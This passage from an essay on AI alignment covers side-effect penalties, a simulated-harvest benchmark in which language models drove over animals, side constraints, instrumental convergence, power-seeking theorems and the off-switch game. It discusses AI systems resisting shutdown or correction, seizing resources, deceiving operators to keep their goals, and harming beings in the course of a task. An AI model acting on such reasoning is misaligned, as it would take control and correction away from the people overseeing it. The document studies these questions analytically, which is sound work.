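The undiscounted total favours the fast route by 100 over ten years. The two routes are equal from then on, so its lead stays at 100 over any longer period. (Over seven years or fewer, the slow route is ahead.)

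With 10% discounting and the first year at full weight, the slow route falls short of a constant 100 by

$$40\,(1+0.9+0.9^2+\dots+0.9^9)\approx 260,$$

while the fast route falls short by 100 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 271. The slow route wins, but only just, and at a discount rate of 8% it would lose. Discounting also protects people in this example only because the bad years come first. If the same three years of zero flourishing began thirty years later, they would add only about 11 to the shortfall.

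Adding up square roots gives extra weight to very bad years, whenever they come. The rule about 50 is stricter, because no later gain can make up for a forbidden year. It excludes the fast route even if flourishing would afterwards rise to 1,000 a year.

An agent might therefore take the fast route for either of two reasons. The true value may give extra weight to terrible years, so that the slow route is better, but the agent's proxy omits this harm. A better proxy would then change the agent's choice. Or the true value may be the plain total, which counts the three lost years in full but is still higher on the fast route because that route reaches 100 sooner. In that case, the agent would choose the fast route even with a proxy that was perfect over policies.

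### Writing the route into the objective

If the proxy omits the harm, its designers can add it, since a reward function can score the route as well as the end state. But knowing what to add is difficult. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) point out in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that a designer has to specify both what the agent should do and everything it should not do on the way. For example, the designer of a robot that carries a box across a room also wants it to avoid a vase in its path, and there are far too many such things to list.

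Researchers have therefore looked for a general penalty on side effects that doesn't need a list. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe the common form. At each step, the agent receives

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $s'$ is a baseline state that represents how things would otherwise have been, $d$ measures how far the actual state departs from it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With a suitable $\beta$, an agent will walk round a vase, because the detour costs it little. It will still break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty.

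Earlier methods had used a cruder measure, which was whether the agent could still get back to the baseline. Under that measure, an agent that had broken one egg had nothing more to lose by setting the kitchen on fire. Relative reachability instead compares how easily the agent can get to every possible state. Let $R(x;y)$ be the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$. In the simplest version it is 1 if the agent can get there at all and 0 if it can't. The measure is then the average loss of reachability,

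$$d(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{s\in\mathcal S}\max\bigl(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\bigr),$$

where $\mathcal S$ is the set of all states.

Suppose a room contains ten vases, each intact or broken, and nothing else in it can change. There are 1,024 possible states, and the agent can reach all of them while every vase is intact. Breaking one vase makes half of them permanently unreachable, so $d$ is 0.5. Breaking all ten leaves only one state, so $d$ is 0.999. The measure is higher for greater damage, but breaking ten vases scores less than twice as high as breaking one. The formula treats all states as equally important, and Krakovna and colleagues suggest that human feedback could provide better weights.

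A second measure, attainable utility preservation, looks at goals instead of states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, start from the observation that damage usually gets in the way of many goals at once. Spilt paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean factory floor, probably including the correct goal that the designers failed to specify. So they give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and penalise it for changing its ability to achieve them:

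$$R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\bigl|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\bigr|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

In this formula, $R$ is the task reward, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most the agent could still earn on auxiliary goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing. For example, suppose a robot could still earn 10, 8 and 2 on three auxiliary goals if it does nothing, but 10, 2 and 2 if it smashes a machine. The fraction is 6/20, or 0.3. With $\lambda$ at 0.67, the value used in most of the tests, smashing the machine lowers the robot's reward by about 0.2, so the robot will take any detour that lowers its reward by less.

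The penalty uses an absolute value, so it also applies when the agent becomes more able. This discourages the agent from disabling its own off-switch, because doing so would let it achieve more than it could if it were shut down.

Turner and colleagues tried the method in five small gridworlds, each designed to test for a different side effect. An agent that planned ahead with a correct model and used this penalty got the best result in all five. An agent with no penalty failed in three, where it pushed a crate into a corner and left it stuck there, bumped into a person, and disabled the off-switch. Five randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour.

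*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) describes a much harder test in SafeLife, a set of environments based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. Each environment has billions of possible states. The test used a single auxiliary goal, which the agent generated by exploring at random. In the task with the most unpredictable surroundings, the penalised agent caused 39% of the side effects of an ordinary agent and earned 11% more reward. In another task it removed only a quarter of the side effects, and in a third it earned less reward than the ordinary agent. These results are encouraging because nobody told the agent which patterns mattered, but they are uneven and far from what a hospital or a power grid would need.

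### Where side-effect penalties fail

Every penalty of this kind needs a baseline, and each of the obvious choices creates a bad incentive. One of Krakovna's gridworlds is a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. If the baseline is the state in which the agent started, the agent takes the sushi off the belt to stop the customer from eating it, which would be an irreversible change. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent leaves the sushi alone, but in other tasks it has an incentive to undo its own work. An agent told to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt lifts it off, collects the reward, and then puts it back to break, because the vase would have broken without the agent.

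Both research groups therefore compared each action with doing nothing at that moment, which fixes the sushi and vase examples but fails on another. An agent opens the front door to go to a shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives the whole penalty for the vase when it opens the door. A broken vase is then the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Krakovna and colleagues recommend going back to the comparison with never having acted, although that baseline led the agent to put the rescued vase back on the belt.

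Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explain why no simple baseline gets both cases right. People want the agent to undo the effects of opening the door, which is only a means to the task, but not to undo saving the vase, which is the task's purpose. A penalty based only on the distance between two states can't distinguish these cases because it lacks information about which changes are consequences of success. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal model of the task, but only for tasks with a definite goal state.

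Doing nothing isn't always safe, either. If an agent driving a car on a winding road did nothing, the car would crash, so an agent penalized only for outcomes worse than those of inaction would receive no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats.

The size of a change is also a poor guide to whether it is good or bad. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a reaction that produces a small amount of poison over one that produces a larger amount of oxygen. Adjusting the penalty doesn't fix this, because a strong penalty shuts the plant down and a weak one leaves the risk of poison. Attainable utility preservation can account for the difference if the designer chooses auxiliary goals that reflect what matters, but then the designer still has to specify values.

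The strength of the penalty is hard to set even when its form is right. In SafeLife, raising it beyond a certain point made the agent stop moving. The natural procedure of starting with a strong penalty and weakening it until the agent does something useful could fail if the range of good settings is so narrow that one step takes the agent from doing nothing to doing harm.

These penalties also poorly match the harm in the two-route example. Suppose everyone survives the three terrible years and recovers completely. The simplest version of relative reachability penalises only irreversible change, so it assigns those years no penalty if every state can still be reached afterwards. It would, however, penalise permanently eradicating a disease, because nobody could then return to a world that had it. Both measures also depend on what the agent can still reach or achieve, which a person's suffering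 may not affect. Side-effect penalties are therefore most useful against lasting damage that designers failed to foresee, such as broken equipment and lost options, and the objective has to account for temporary suffering in some other way.

### Describing the route in words

Developers of language-model agents can write the route into the goal more directly by telling the agent in plain language to behave well. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested what difference this makes. Nine language models each drove two simulated tractors to bring in a corn harvest. Whenever an animal blocked the way, the tractor stopped and the model chose whether to drive over it, which used no extra fuel, or swerve round it, which usually used two units. Every tractor started with more than enough fuel to bring in the harvest without hitting anything.

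A neutral briefing gave the models two criteria, crops delivered and teamwork. A moral briefing added a third, morality, and left the models to decide what it meant. Neither briefing mentioned the animals. All six reasoning models compared drove over more than 84% of the animals they met under the neutral briefing, but five of them drove over fewer than 6% under the moral one.

The models could work the controls, since they almost never hit rocks, which used up ten units of fuel. Under the neutral briefing, they avoided the obstacle that carried a fuel penalty and drove over those that didn't. The harm didn't help the harvest either. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra killed only three animals in all its shifts under the moral briefing and still brought in the best harvest.

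The moral instruction described the route in a single word and greatly changed the models' behaviour, but a few irrelevant details partly undid the change. Adding four lines about how the tractor drives raised the kill rate from 3% to 18% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and from 4% to 39% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Filler text of the same length had no such effect. The experiment is only a game, and a model may treat simulated pigs more casually than real ones, although both briefings asked it to act as if the consequences were real.

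Other safeguards work from outside the agent's objective. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes one that blocks hard-to-reverse actions. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapt attainable utility preservation to language-model agents. Their method uses scores from several weaker overseers and strengthens the penalty after each observed violation.

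### When the true value accepts the harm

None of these methods helps if the true value itself favours the fast route. A person who thinks only the total matters should regret the three lost years and choose them anyway. Those who reject this conclusion usually think some ways of treating people are unjustified however large the gain.

Robert Nozick gave this view its best-known form in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He argued that rights are side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal, rather than goals to promote. A passage quoted in the University of Virginia's lecture slides *Nozick on Rights* (2019) contrasts this with the goal of minimising total rights violations, which "allows you to violate the rights" of some people if doing so reduces violations overall.

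Lecture notes from Pomona College illustrate the difference with a sheriff who can execute an innocent man to stop a riot that would otherwise kill ten innocent people. Someone who wants as few unjust killings as possible has a reason to execute the man. Someone who treats the right not to be killed as a side constraint must refuse, even though more people will then die unjustly. A utilitarian can reply that the execution might have other bad consequences, such as destroying trust in the law, but these rule it out only if they outweigh the deaths it would prevent.

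Nozick's reason for constraints is that people are separate. When one person accepts pain now for a benefit later, the same person bears the pain and gets the benefit. When a society sacrifices some people for others, there is no larger being that benefits. In the two-route example, some people may die in the second year and never see the fourth. The undiscounted total counts their loss as if a single person accepted it for a later gain and lived through the whole period.

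Another defence starts from the view, which most people hold, that nobody has to give up their own life or health whenever this would produce the best overall result. That freedom would be worth little if somebody else could impose the same sacrifice by force. So if the farmers and patients in the example may decline to give up three years, an agent that takes those years from them wrongs them.

Turning a side constraint into an objective is harder than it looks. Suppose a developer subtracts 1,000 points for every forced vaccination. An agent with this objective would vaccinate one person by force if that stopped somebody else from doing it to two. Suppose the developer subtracts points only when the agent itself uses force. The agent would then use force today if it expected that it would otherwise use force twice tomorrow. Nozick's constraint forbids both. To follow it, the agent has to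 choose the best policy from a restricted set,

$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi_{\text{permitted}}}J(\pi),$$

where $\Pi_{\text{permitted}}$ contains only policies that never use force and $J$ is the true value of everything else.

In the model used by Marklund and colleagues, the value of an outcome doesn't depend on how it came about. A death the agent causes therefore gets the same score as one it fails to prevent, unless the description of the outcome records who did what.

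The rule that no year may fall below 50 resembles a side constraint but isn't one. A storm could push flourishing below 50 without anybody violating a right. The slow route keeps the level at 60, but it might do so by enslaving a few people for the benefit of the rest. The rule would protect individuals only if it applied to each person's flourishing rather than to the total.

Constraints have problems of their own. Almost everything an agent does carries some risk of harm, so a rule against any risk would stop an AI system from dispatching an ambulance. If the rule allows small risks, somebody has to decide how small, and that decision again weighs harm against benefit. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) objects that Nozick slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". The separateness of persons may give rights some weight against the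 general good without making them absolute. Nozick left open whether a constraint might be broken to prevent a catastrophe. Many people similarly think the sheriff should refuse to kill one person to save ten but perhaps not to save ten million.

Such limits are hardest to maintain when the future at stake is very large. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) argues that advanced technology could one day support an enormous number of happy lives across the accessible universe. Each year of delay therefore loses lives that could have been worth living, and on plausible assumptions the loss is extremely large. Bostrom nevertheless concludes that standard utilitarians should maximise the probability that this future ever arrives, even if it arrives later.

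A simple calculation shows why safety matters more than speed. If the good future would last a billion years at a steady level, a one-year delay would lose a billionth of its value. Raising the chance of reaching that future by one percentage point would make up for a delay of ten million years. Bostrom's argument is therefore a case against reckless haste, and an AI system that accepted it would tolerate very long delays to reduce risks to the future as a whole.

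An agent that maximised the expected total would not necessarily be gentle with people alive today. In the two-route example, three years at 0 instead of 50 reduced the total by 150 units. A future that lasts a million years at 100 a year adds 100 million units, so the agent would accept those three years if they raised the chance of that future by more than about 1.5 in a million. Bostrom doesn't recommend this. But the same reasoning that favours caution about extinction would justify almost any present harm that made such a future even slightly more likely. Only a constraint or a different view of value would rule out such harm.

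People have often reasoned this way with bad results. A commenter on *Managing risks while trying to do good*, a post about well-intentioned harm, observes that the harm is immediate and concrete, while the future value meant to justify it is often theoretical and rests on doubtful models of the world. Another commenter gives the French Revolution as a harder case. It ended serfdom and led to lasting improvements in people's lives, but millions died in the wars that followed, and less ruthless leaders might have achieved the same with fewer deaths.

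### Is accepted harm misalignment?

One answer is that it isn't, because the agent by assumption pursues the true value perfectly, so every route with less harm would have been worse overall. People accept such trade-offs from one another, as when a government closes schools to slow an epidemic. Anyone who objects to the three lost years has found a fault in the theory of value, and should dispute the theory instead of blaming the agent for following it.

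The other answer is that an AI system's conduct has to be acceptable to the people it affects, regardless of the total. Those who lose three years of their lives have an objection even if the arithmetic is correct, because they never agreed to the exchange and some of them will get nothing from it. On this view, an agent that overrides them is misaligned with them even if it is aligned with the total.

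The first answer is right about the formal models, but those models assume a true value $J$. The second answer gives reason to doubt that a $J$ favouring the fast route is the true value. Suppose everyone in the society understood how the fast route would harm them and agreed to it. Few people would then call the agent misaligned, although the yearly figures would be the same. If consent makes that much difference, a function of yearly flourishing alone omits something people have reason to care about, and part of the harm that seemed to be accepted was overlooked.

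## The case that good ends give an agent reasons for harmful means

Suppose an AI system's objective does count consent, suffering caused along the way, and everything else that people have reason to care about. The system still needs resources such as money, computers and time to pursue it. It may have to take these from people who want them for something else, or keep running when people want to switch it off. Some researchers argue that almost any goal, including a good one, gives a capable agent reasons to do such things.

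### Means that serve almost any end

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in *The basic AI drives* (2008). He claimed that almost all advanced AI systems would try to protect themselves and their goals, and to acquire resources. For example, he argued that unless its designers took special care, a chess-playing robot would resist attempts to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety.

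The robot needs no hostility or fear to do any of this. It can't win games while it is off, and it needs computing power to play. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that money would buy it chess books and tutors. Copies of itself would be a safeguard against accidents, but it would still protect itself because it could be surer of its own commitment to chess than of theirs. It would also resist changes to its goal, since a robot that preferred draughts would win fewer games of chess. Omohundro calls these tendencies drives because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

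Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain subgoals, because achieving them would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations.

Human flourishing is one of these goals. Imagine a medical AI system that saves 120,000 lives a year. It estimates that shutting it down for a month-long inspection would lead to 10,000 deaths, and that a botched rewrite of its goal could lead to far more. The chess robot would lose only some games, so the agent with the better goal has the stronger reason to resist.

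But other reasons can outweigh this one. Instrumental convergence doesn't refute the claim that an agent whose proxy is perfect over policies chooses the best policy available to it, but it suggests where the agent's choices are most likely to conflict with what people want at the time.

### Taking what other people use

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) build a simple model of the conflict over resources. They divide the universe into regions, each of which may contain resources that an agent can use elsewhere. The agent adds up the values of the regions' final states and chooses the plan with the highest total.

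Suppose the agent is indifferent to one region, can extract more resources there than it uses up, for example by building solar panels, and can use those resources to achieve more elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal plan then takes resources from that region.

A second theorem covers an agent that cares about the region to some extent. Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference that the region's final state can make to the agent's total. Let $u$ be the best result it can achieve elsewhere without outside resources, and $U$ the result it can achieve elsewhere with resources from the region. If

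$$U>u+\Delta,$$

every optimal plan still takes them. For example, suppose $u$ is 50 and $U$ is 80. If the region's state matters by at most 20, the agent will exploit it even if this leaves the region in its worst possible state. If the region's state can matter by 40, the theorem no longer applies.

The agent in this model will trade with the people in a region as long as it gains more from cooperating than from taking what they have. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also argue that the abundance of matter and energy in space wouldn't lead a powerful AI system to leave people alone, because it could use those resources and the Earth's as well. It would spare the Earth only if exploiting it took more resources than it yielded.

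Caring about a region doesn't lead the agent to leave it alone, either. In one example, each region is a string of bits, and the agent wants as many ones as possible, with some regions counting for more than others. It can burn a bit for energy or spend energy to turn a zero into a one. In regions it cares about, it sets nearly every bit to one or burns it. If people lived there and wanted a different pattern, they would lose that pattern.

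Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume at this point that the agent's values are independent of human ones. An agent with a perfect proxy would instead reshape the region in ways people have reason to want. But an objective that counts only final states would still let the agent dispossess people for a time. If the objective also counted what happens along the way, the agent would have to weigh that harm against the gain.

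For this reason, the philosopher David Thorstad says in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that the model doesn't take readers far beyond familiar discussions of moral trade-offs. This seems right about the second theorem, which comes down to the claim that an agent will sacrifice a region when it values the gains elsewhere more. Whether the sacrifice is wrong depends on whether the agent's valuations are correct.

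### What the power theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to establish something more general, without assuming any particular goal. They define the power of a state as an agent's average ability to achieve different goals from there:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb E_R\bigl[V_R^*(s,\gamma)-R(s)\bigr].$$

Here $V_R^*(s,\gamma)$ is the largest total discounted reward that an agent with reward function $R$ can collect from state $s$ onwards. The formula subtracts the reward for $s$ itself, which the agent can no longer affect, and the fraction in front converts the total into an average per step.

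Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can stay put or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers. More options mean more power, even though the extra option is worthless for half of the possible goals.

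To make claims about "most" reward functions, Turner and colleagues take a reward function and shuffle its numbers among the states in every possible way. For example, suppose a robot can reach any of ten states, including "off", and stay there for ever. Each state has a different reward, and the robot's objective is the highest long-run average. The highest reward falls on "off" in a tenth of the shuffles, so the best policy avoids shutdown in the other nine tenths.

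The general proof pairs up shuffles of the rewards. For each shuffle that makes the side with fewer options better, swapping rewards between matching states produces another that makes the side with more options better. The side with fewer options is therefore never better under a majority of shuffles. Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player. Death leads to a single "game over" screen, while survival leaves thousands of other states within reach. Staying alive is therefore better under most reward functions, although hardly any of them resemble the game's real score.

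These results concern optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe. The shutdown result also requires an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward, and it describes where such agents tend to end up but not how they get there. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that farsighted agents would also accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Seeking power is also not always optimal. In one example from Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), one move leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, but the move to the higher-power state is optimal with probability only 1/3.

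The theorem implies little about an objective chosen because it matches flourishing. Most shuffles of that objective are absurd. One might give a famine a healthy town's score. Even if most shuffles favour avoiding shutdown, the original may not. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers may be more likely to specify some shuffles than others.

A more direct argument about flourishing, which doesn't rely on counting, is that a system that is good at helping people can usually help more while it is running. This argument also has exceptions that can't be derived from the theorem. The system may have finished its work, a better one may be ready to replace it, or people may have good reason to run their own affairs even if they do it less well.

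### From useful to worth any price

Thorstad's main objection is that neither theorem proves enough. He is concerned about an AI system permanently depriving humanity of control over its future. For that to happen, it isn't enough that power is useful to many agents. They must also pursue it far enough to cause a catastrophe. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that money would serve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

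This objection is especially strong against an agent with a perfect proxy, because those concerns are part of what the proxy measures. But it addresses a very large harm. An agent might hide a fault from inspectors, or delay a shutdown by a week, without wanting to rule anyone. Such acts would still be intermediate misalignment, but they require a much weaker incentive than the one Thorstad argues against.

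He also challenges the method of counting reward functions. Suppose designers replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, and where it can only count sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Either this is an easy solution, or a sensible agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same. Thorstad prefers the second answer, and points out that it undermines the original argument. If thousands of sheep-counting states deserve no more weight than one "off" state, the number of states an agent can reach is a poor guide to what it will do.

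Another example concerns how agents acquire their goals. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If those numbers were swapped, he would be a robber, and if blackmail and murder were added to the list, most ways of shuffling the numbers would make him a criminal. It doesn't follow that he was lucky not to become one, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random. Similarly, a training process that teaches an AI system something about morality doesn't pick its reward function at random.

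Both examples show that a claim about most reward functions doesn't establish the same claim about most AI systems, but they don't weaken the direct argument. Developers usually want a system to do things it can't do when switched off, so the goals they choose will often favour staying on, regardless of how many states Dreamland has.

### Does the agent understand what else matters?

Thorstad also complains that the AI system in many arguments is clever enough to overpower humanity but can't grasp why it shouldn't. In a well-known example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and within weeks it has given every living person tumours so that it can test millions of compounds.

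To show that current models reject harmful means to a good end, Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused, answering that its goal would be to save lives and end suffering without causing unnecessary harm. Thorstad concludes that the model treated curing cancer as one aim among others, even though his prompt had made it the only one.

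The exchange counts against the idea that an AI system must take such an instruction literally because it can't understand anything else. It is much weaker evidence of how a system would act. Thorstad asked one model, GPT-4o, two questions, and the second named the atrocity. He describes the model as far from the best, and it only had to say what it would do. In the simulated corn harvest, models had to act, and the reasoning models drove over most animals when their briefing didn't mention morality. A model can know that something is wrong without considering it when it acts, so controlled tests and real incidents are better evidence of its conduct than a conversation.

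Moral understanding also doesn't determine how an agent with a good goal will respond to its own shutdown. The medical system that saves 120,000 lives a year would reject the tumour plan for the reasons GPT-4o gave. But the same concern for life gives it a reason to resist being shut down for inspection, because 10,000 people will die during the inspection.

### The off-switch game

Whether the system should accept the inspection depends on how likely it and its inspectors each are to be wrong. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analyse this choice in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Shutdown has a value of 0.

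Suppose an action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. If the robot waits for a human who never errs, the good action goes ahead and the bad one doesn't, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. But suppose the human makes the wrong call 40% of the time, whichever kind of action it is. Waiting is then worth

$$0.6\times0.6\times10-0.4\times0.4\times10=2,$$

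the same as acting at once. The table adds cases in which the robot is 99% sure.

| Chance that the action is good | Value if it is bad | Human error rate | Act at once | Wait for the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −10 | 0% | 2 | 6 |
| 60% | −10 | 40% | 2 | 2 |
| 99% | −10 | 0% | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| 99% | −10 | 5% | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| 99% | −1,000 | 5% | −0.1 | 8.9 |

When the possible gain and loss are equal, acting is worth $10(2p-1)$ and waiting is worth $10(p-e)$, where $p$ is the chance that the action is good and $e$ is the human's error rate. Waiting is better only if $e$ is less than $1-p$, which means the human must be less likely to be wrong than the robot. If the robot is 99% confident, a human error rate of 5% is too high to justify waiting. The last row shows that a much larger possible loss can reverse this result, provided that the robot takes the loss seriously.

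Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by waiting for a perfectly rational human, and does strictly better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. They also study a human who errs less often when more is at stake. Suppose the robot's beliefs about the action's value form a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is then

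$$\sigma^2\,\mathbb E[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C),$$

where $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human permits an action worth $U$, $\pi'(U)$ is how steeply that probability rises with $U$, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the human responds to what is really at stake. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the human's interventions were as random as lightning. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

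Designers can't solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible. A robot with no information about what people want would have no basis for choosing which action to propose. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the real uncertainty, and extra doubt reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from.

A known, perfect objective would remove the doubt that made the robot defer. If the robot knows exactly what people value and what its action will do, $p$ is 1. It then gains nothing by waiting and loses something whenever the human might err. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't give the child an off switch.

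A robot with the right goal may still lack facts, so some doubt would remain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a human who has those facts might see that the robot's plan would be disastrous. The robot then has a reason to wait, as long as it realises that the human may know something it doesn't. They also admit that the human is the only source of information in their game. If the robot could learn the same things elsewhere, it might disable the switch first, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself.

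### Neth's criticism of the game

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, accepts the mathematics but thinks the assumptions are too strong. In his example, a robot assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice always answered correctly, asking would be worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, since she would like the hotel with probability 0.9 and gain 45 on average if she did.

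That leaves Rob an advantage of only 0.5 for asking. Now suppose Alice's answer is misleading with probability $\epsilon$, because Rob mishears her or because she is lying or deceiving herself. Asking is then worth

$$0.9(1-\epsilon)\times45-0.1\epsilon\times5=40.5-41\epsilon,$$

so Rob does better to book without asking if $\epsilon$ is above about 1.2%. Neth adds that a lower error rate wouldn't restore the guarantee, because Rob could also be more confident.

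Rob would still be willing to listen to Alice if it didn't have to obey her. With $\epsilon$ at 2%, the booking has an expected value of about 2.8 even after Alice says "no", because she loses only 5 on average if she really dislikes the hotel but gains 45 if her answer was a mistake. Rob would therefore book anyway. So showing that a robot has reason to learn what people want doesn't show that it will let them stop it.

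Some agents might not even want more information. The mathematician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility, but his proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid evidence because the evidence could mislead it. A realistic agent also can't be certain that it will update correctly, because exact updating is too hard to compute in general.

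Neth argues that even if failures to defer are rare, a single one could be irreversible, and that people send misleading signals about their preferences all the time. The worst outcome in his hotel example is only −10. If it were −1,000, an agent that gave it even a 1% chance would usually wait, as the last row of the table shows. The danger comes from an agent whose initial beliefs nearly rule out the disaster that people are trying to prevent. Neth thinks specifying those beliefs correctly may be as hard as specifying a reward function correctly, the task that the off-switch game was supposed to make unnecessary.

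*The shutdown problem* (2024) presents three theorems suggesting that an agent can meet conditions that look harmless and still often try to stop people from pressing its shutdown button, or to make them press it, even when doing so means giving up something else it values.

### When the agent is right and nobody can tell

Suppose an agent's goal is perfect, its predictions are sound, and people are about to stop it by mistake. Judged by the immediate result, resisting would be right. But an agent with a flawed goal and the same confidence would also conclude that it should resist.

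Suppose 1,000 agents are equally sure of themselves, but 900 are right and 100 are mistaken. Each proposes one action. The right agents' actions are worth 10 each and the mistaken agents' actions −1,000. People can't tell which agents are right, but they judge each proposal correctly 95% of the time, so they would reject 45 good proposals and 95 bad ones. All 140 rejected agents would believe that people were wrong, and 45 of them would be correct. If all 140 went ahead anyway, the good actions would add 450 and the bad ones would subtract 95,000. Letting agents override people would do more good than harm on average only if there were more than 1,900 right agents for every mistaken one.

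An agent with the right goal that considers only its own case compares 10 with 0 and resists being stopped. People want it to stop because they have to consider all the agents they might be facing. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because the agent is using information about its goal that it can't convincingly share.

People couldn't rely on the agent's word that its goal is good, because a mistaken agent would say the same, either sincerely or to avoid correction. Benson-Tilsen and Soares note that an agent with a misspecified goal could have an incentive to deceive its operators in order to keep that goal. A long record of good behaviour would help, but a flawed agent might behave well until it had the power to do otherwise, and random tests can miss the rare cases in which a value function goes badly wrong. Studying the agent's internal workings is the most promising method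 in principle, because it doesn't rely on what the agent chooses to show, but Thorstad acknowledges that even current systems remain difficult to interpret.

Even if researchers overcame that difficulty and could read the agent's objective exactly, they would still have to decide whether it matched human flourishing. People can't write down what flourishing is or agree on how to weigh its parts. If pursuing the objective led to a surprising choice, the researchers wouldn't know whether the agent had understood flourishing better than they did or had misunderstood it.

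An agent with a perfect proxy might take all this into account. An honest treasurer submits to an audit that she knows will find nothing, because a rule that excused everyone who felt sure of their own honesty would excuse embezzlers too. In the same way, resistance by a good AI system could frighten people, weaken the oversight that protects them from bad systems, and take a decision away from those who have reason to make it themselves. A proxy that is perfect over policies counts these costs, so it may rank accepting an unjustified shutdown above resisting it. (Some researchers would go further and make acceptance of correction the agent's only goal.)

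But accepting shutdown won't always serve the true value. If the medical system were holding back an epidemic that would otherwise kill millions within a week, the deaths could outweigh the benefits of accepting shutdown. A system that wrongly believed it was holding back such an epidemic would also refuse to stop, and would give its operators the same explanation.

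## Planning for the right objective with a wrong model of the world

An AI system can have exactly the right goal and still be mistaken about the facts. Suppose a hospital's system aims to cure as many patients as possible, and nothing else matters in this case. Treatment A cures 70 patients in 100. Treatment B cures 50, but the system's world model predicts 90. The system chooses B, so about 20 fewer patients in every 100 recover than would have on A. A better objective wouldn't have helped, because the system already has the right goal and its mistake is in predicting how many patients B will cure.

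### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

A model that overrates some treatments and underrates others will tend to overrate the one the agent picks. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied decision-makers who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. Even if the estimates are right on average, the chosen option tends to turn out worse than its estimate, because an option is more likely to have the highest estimate if its value was overestimated.

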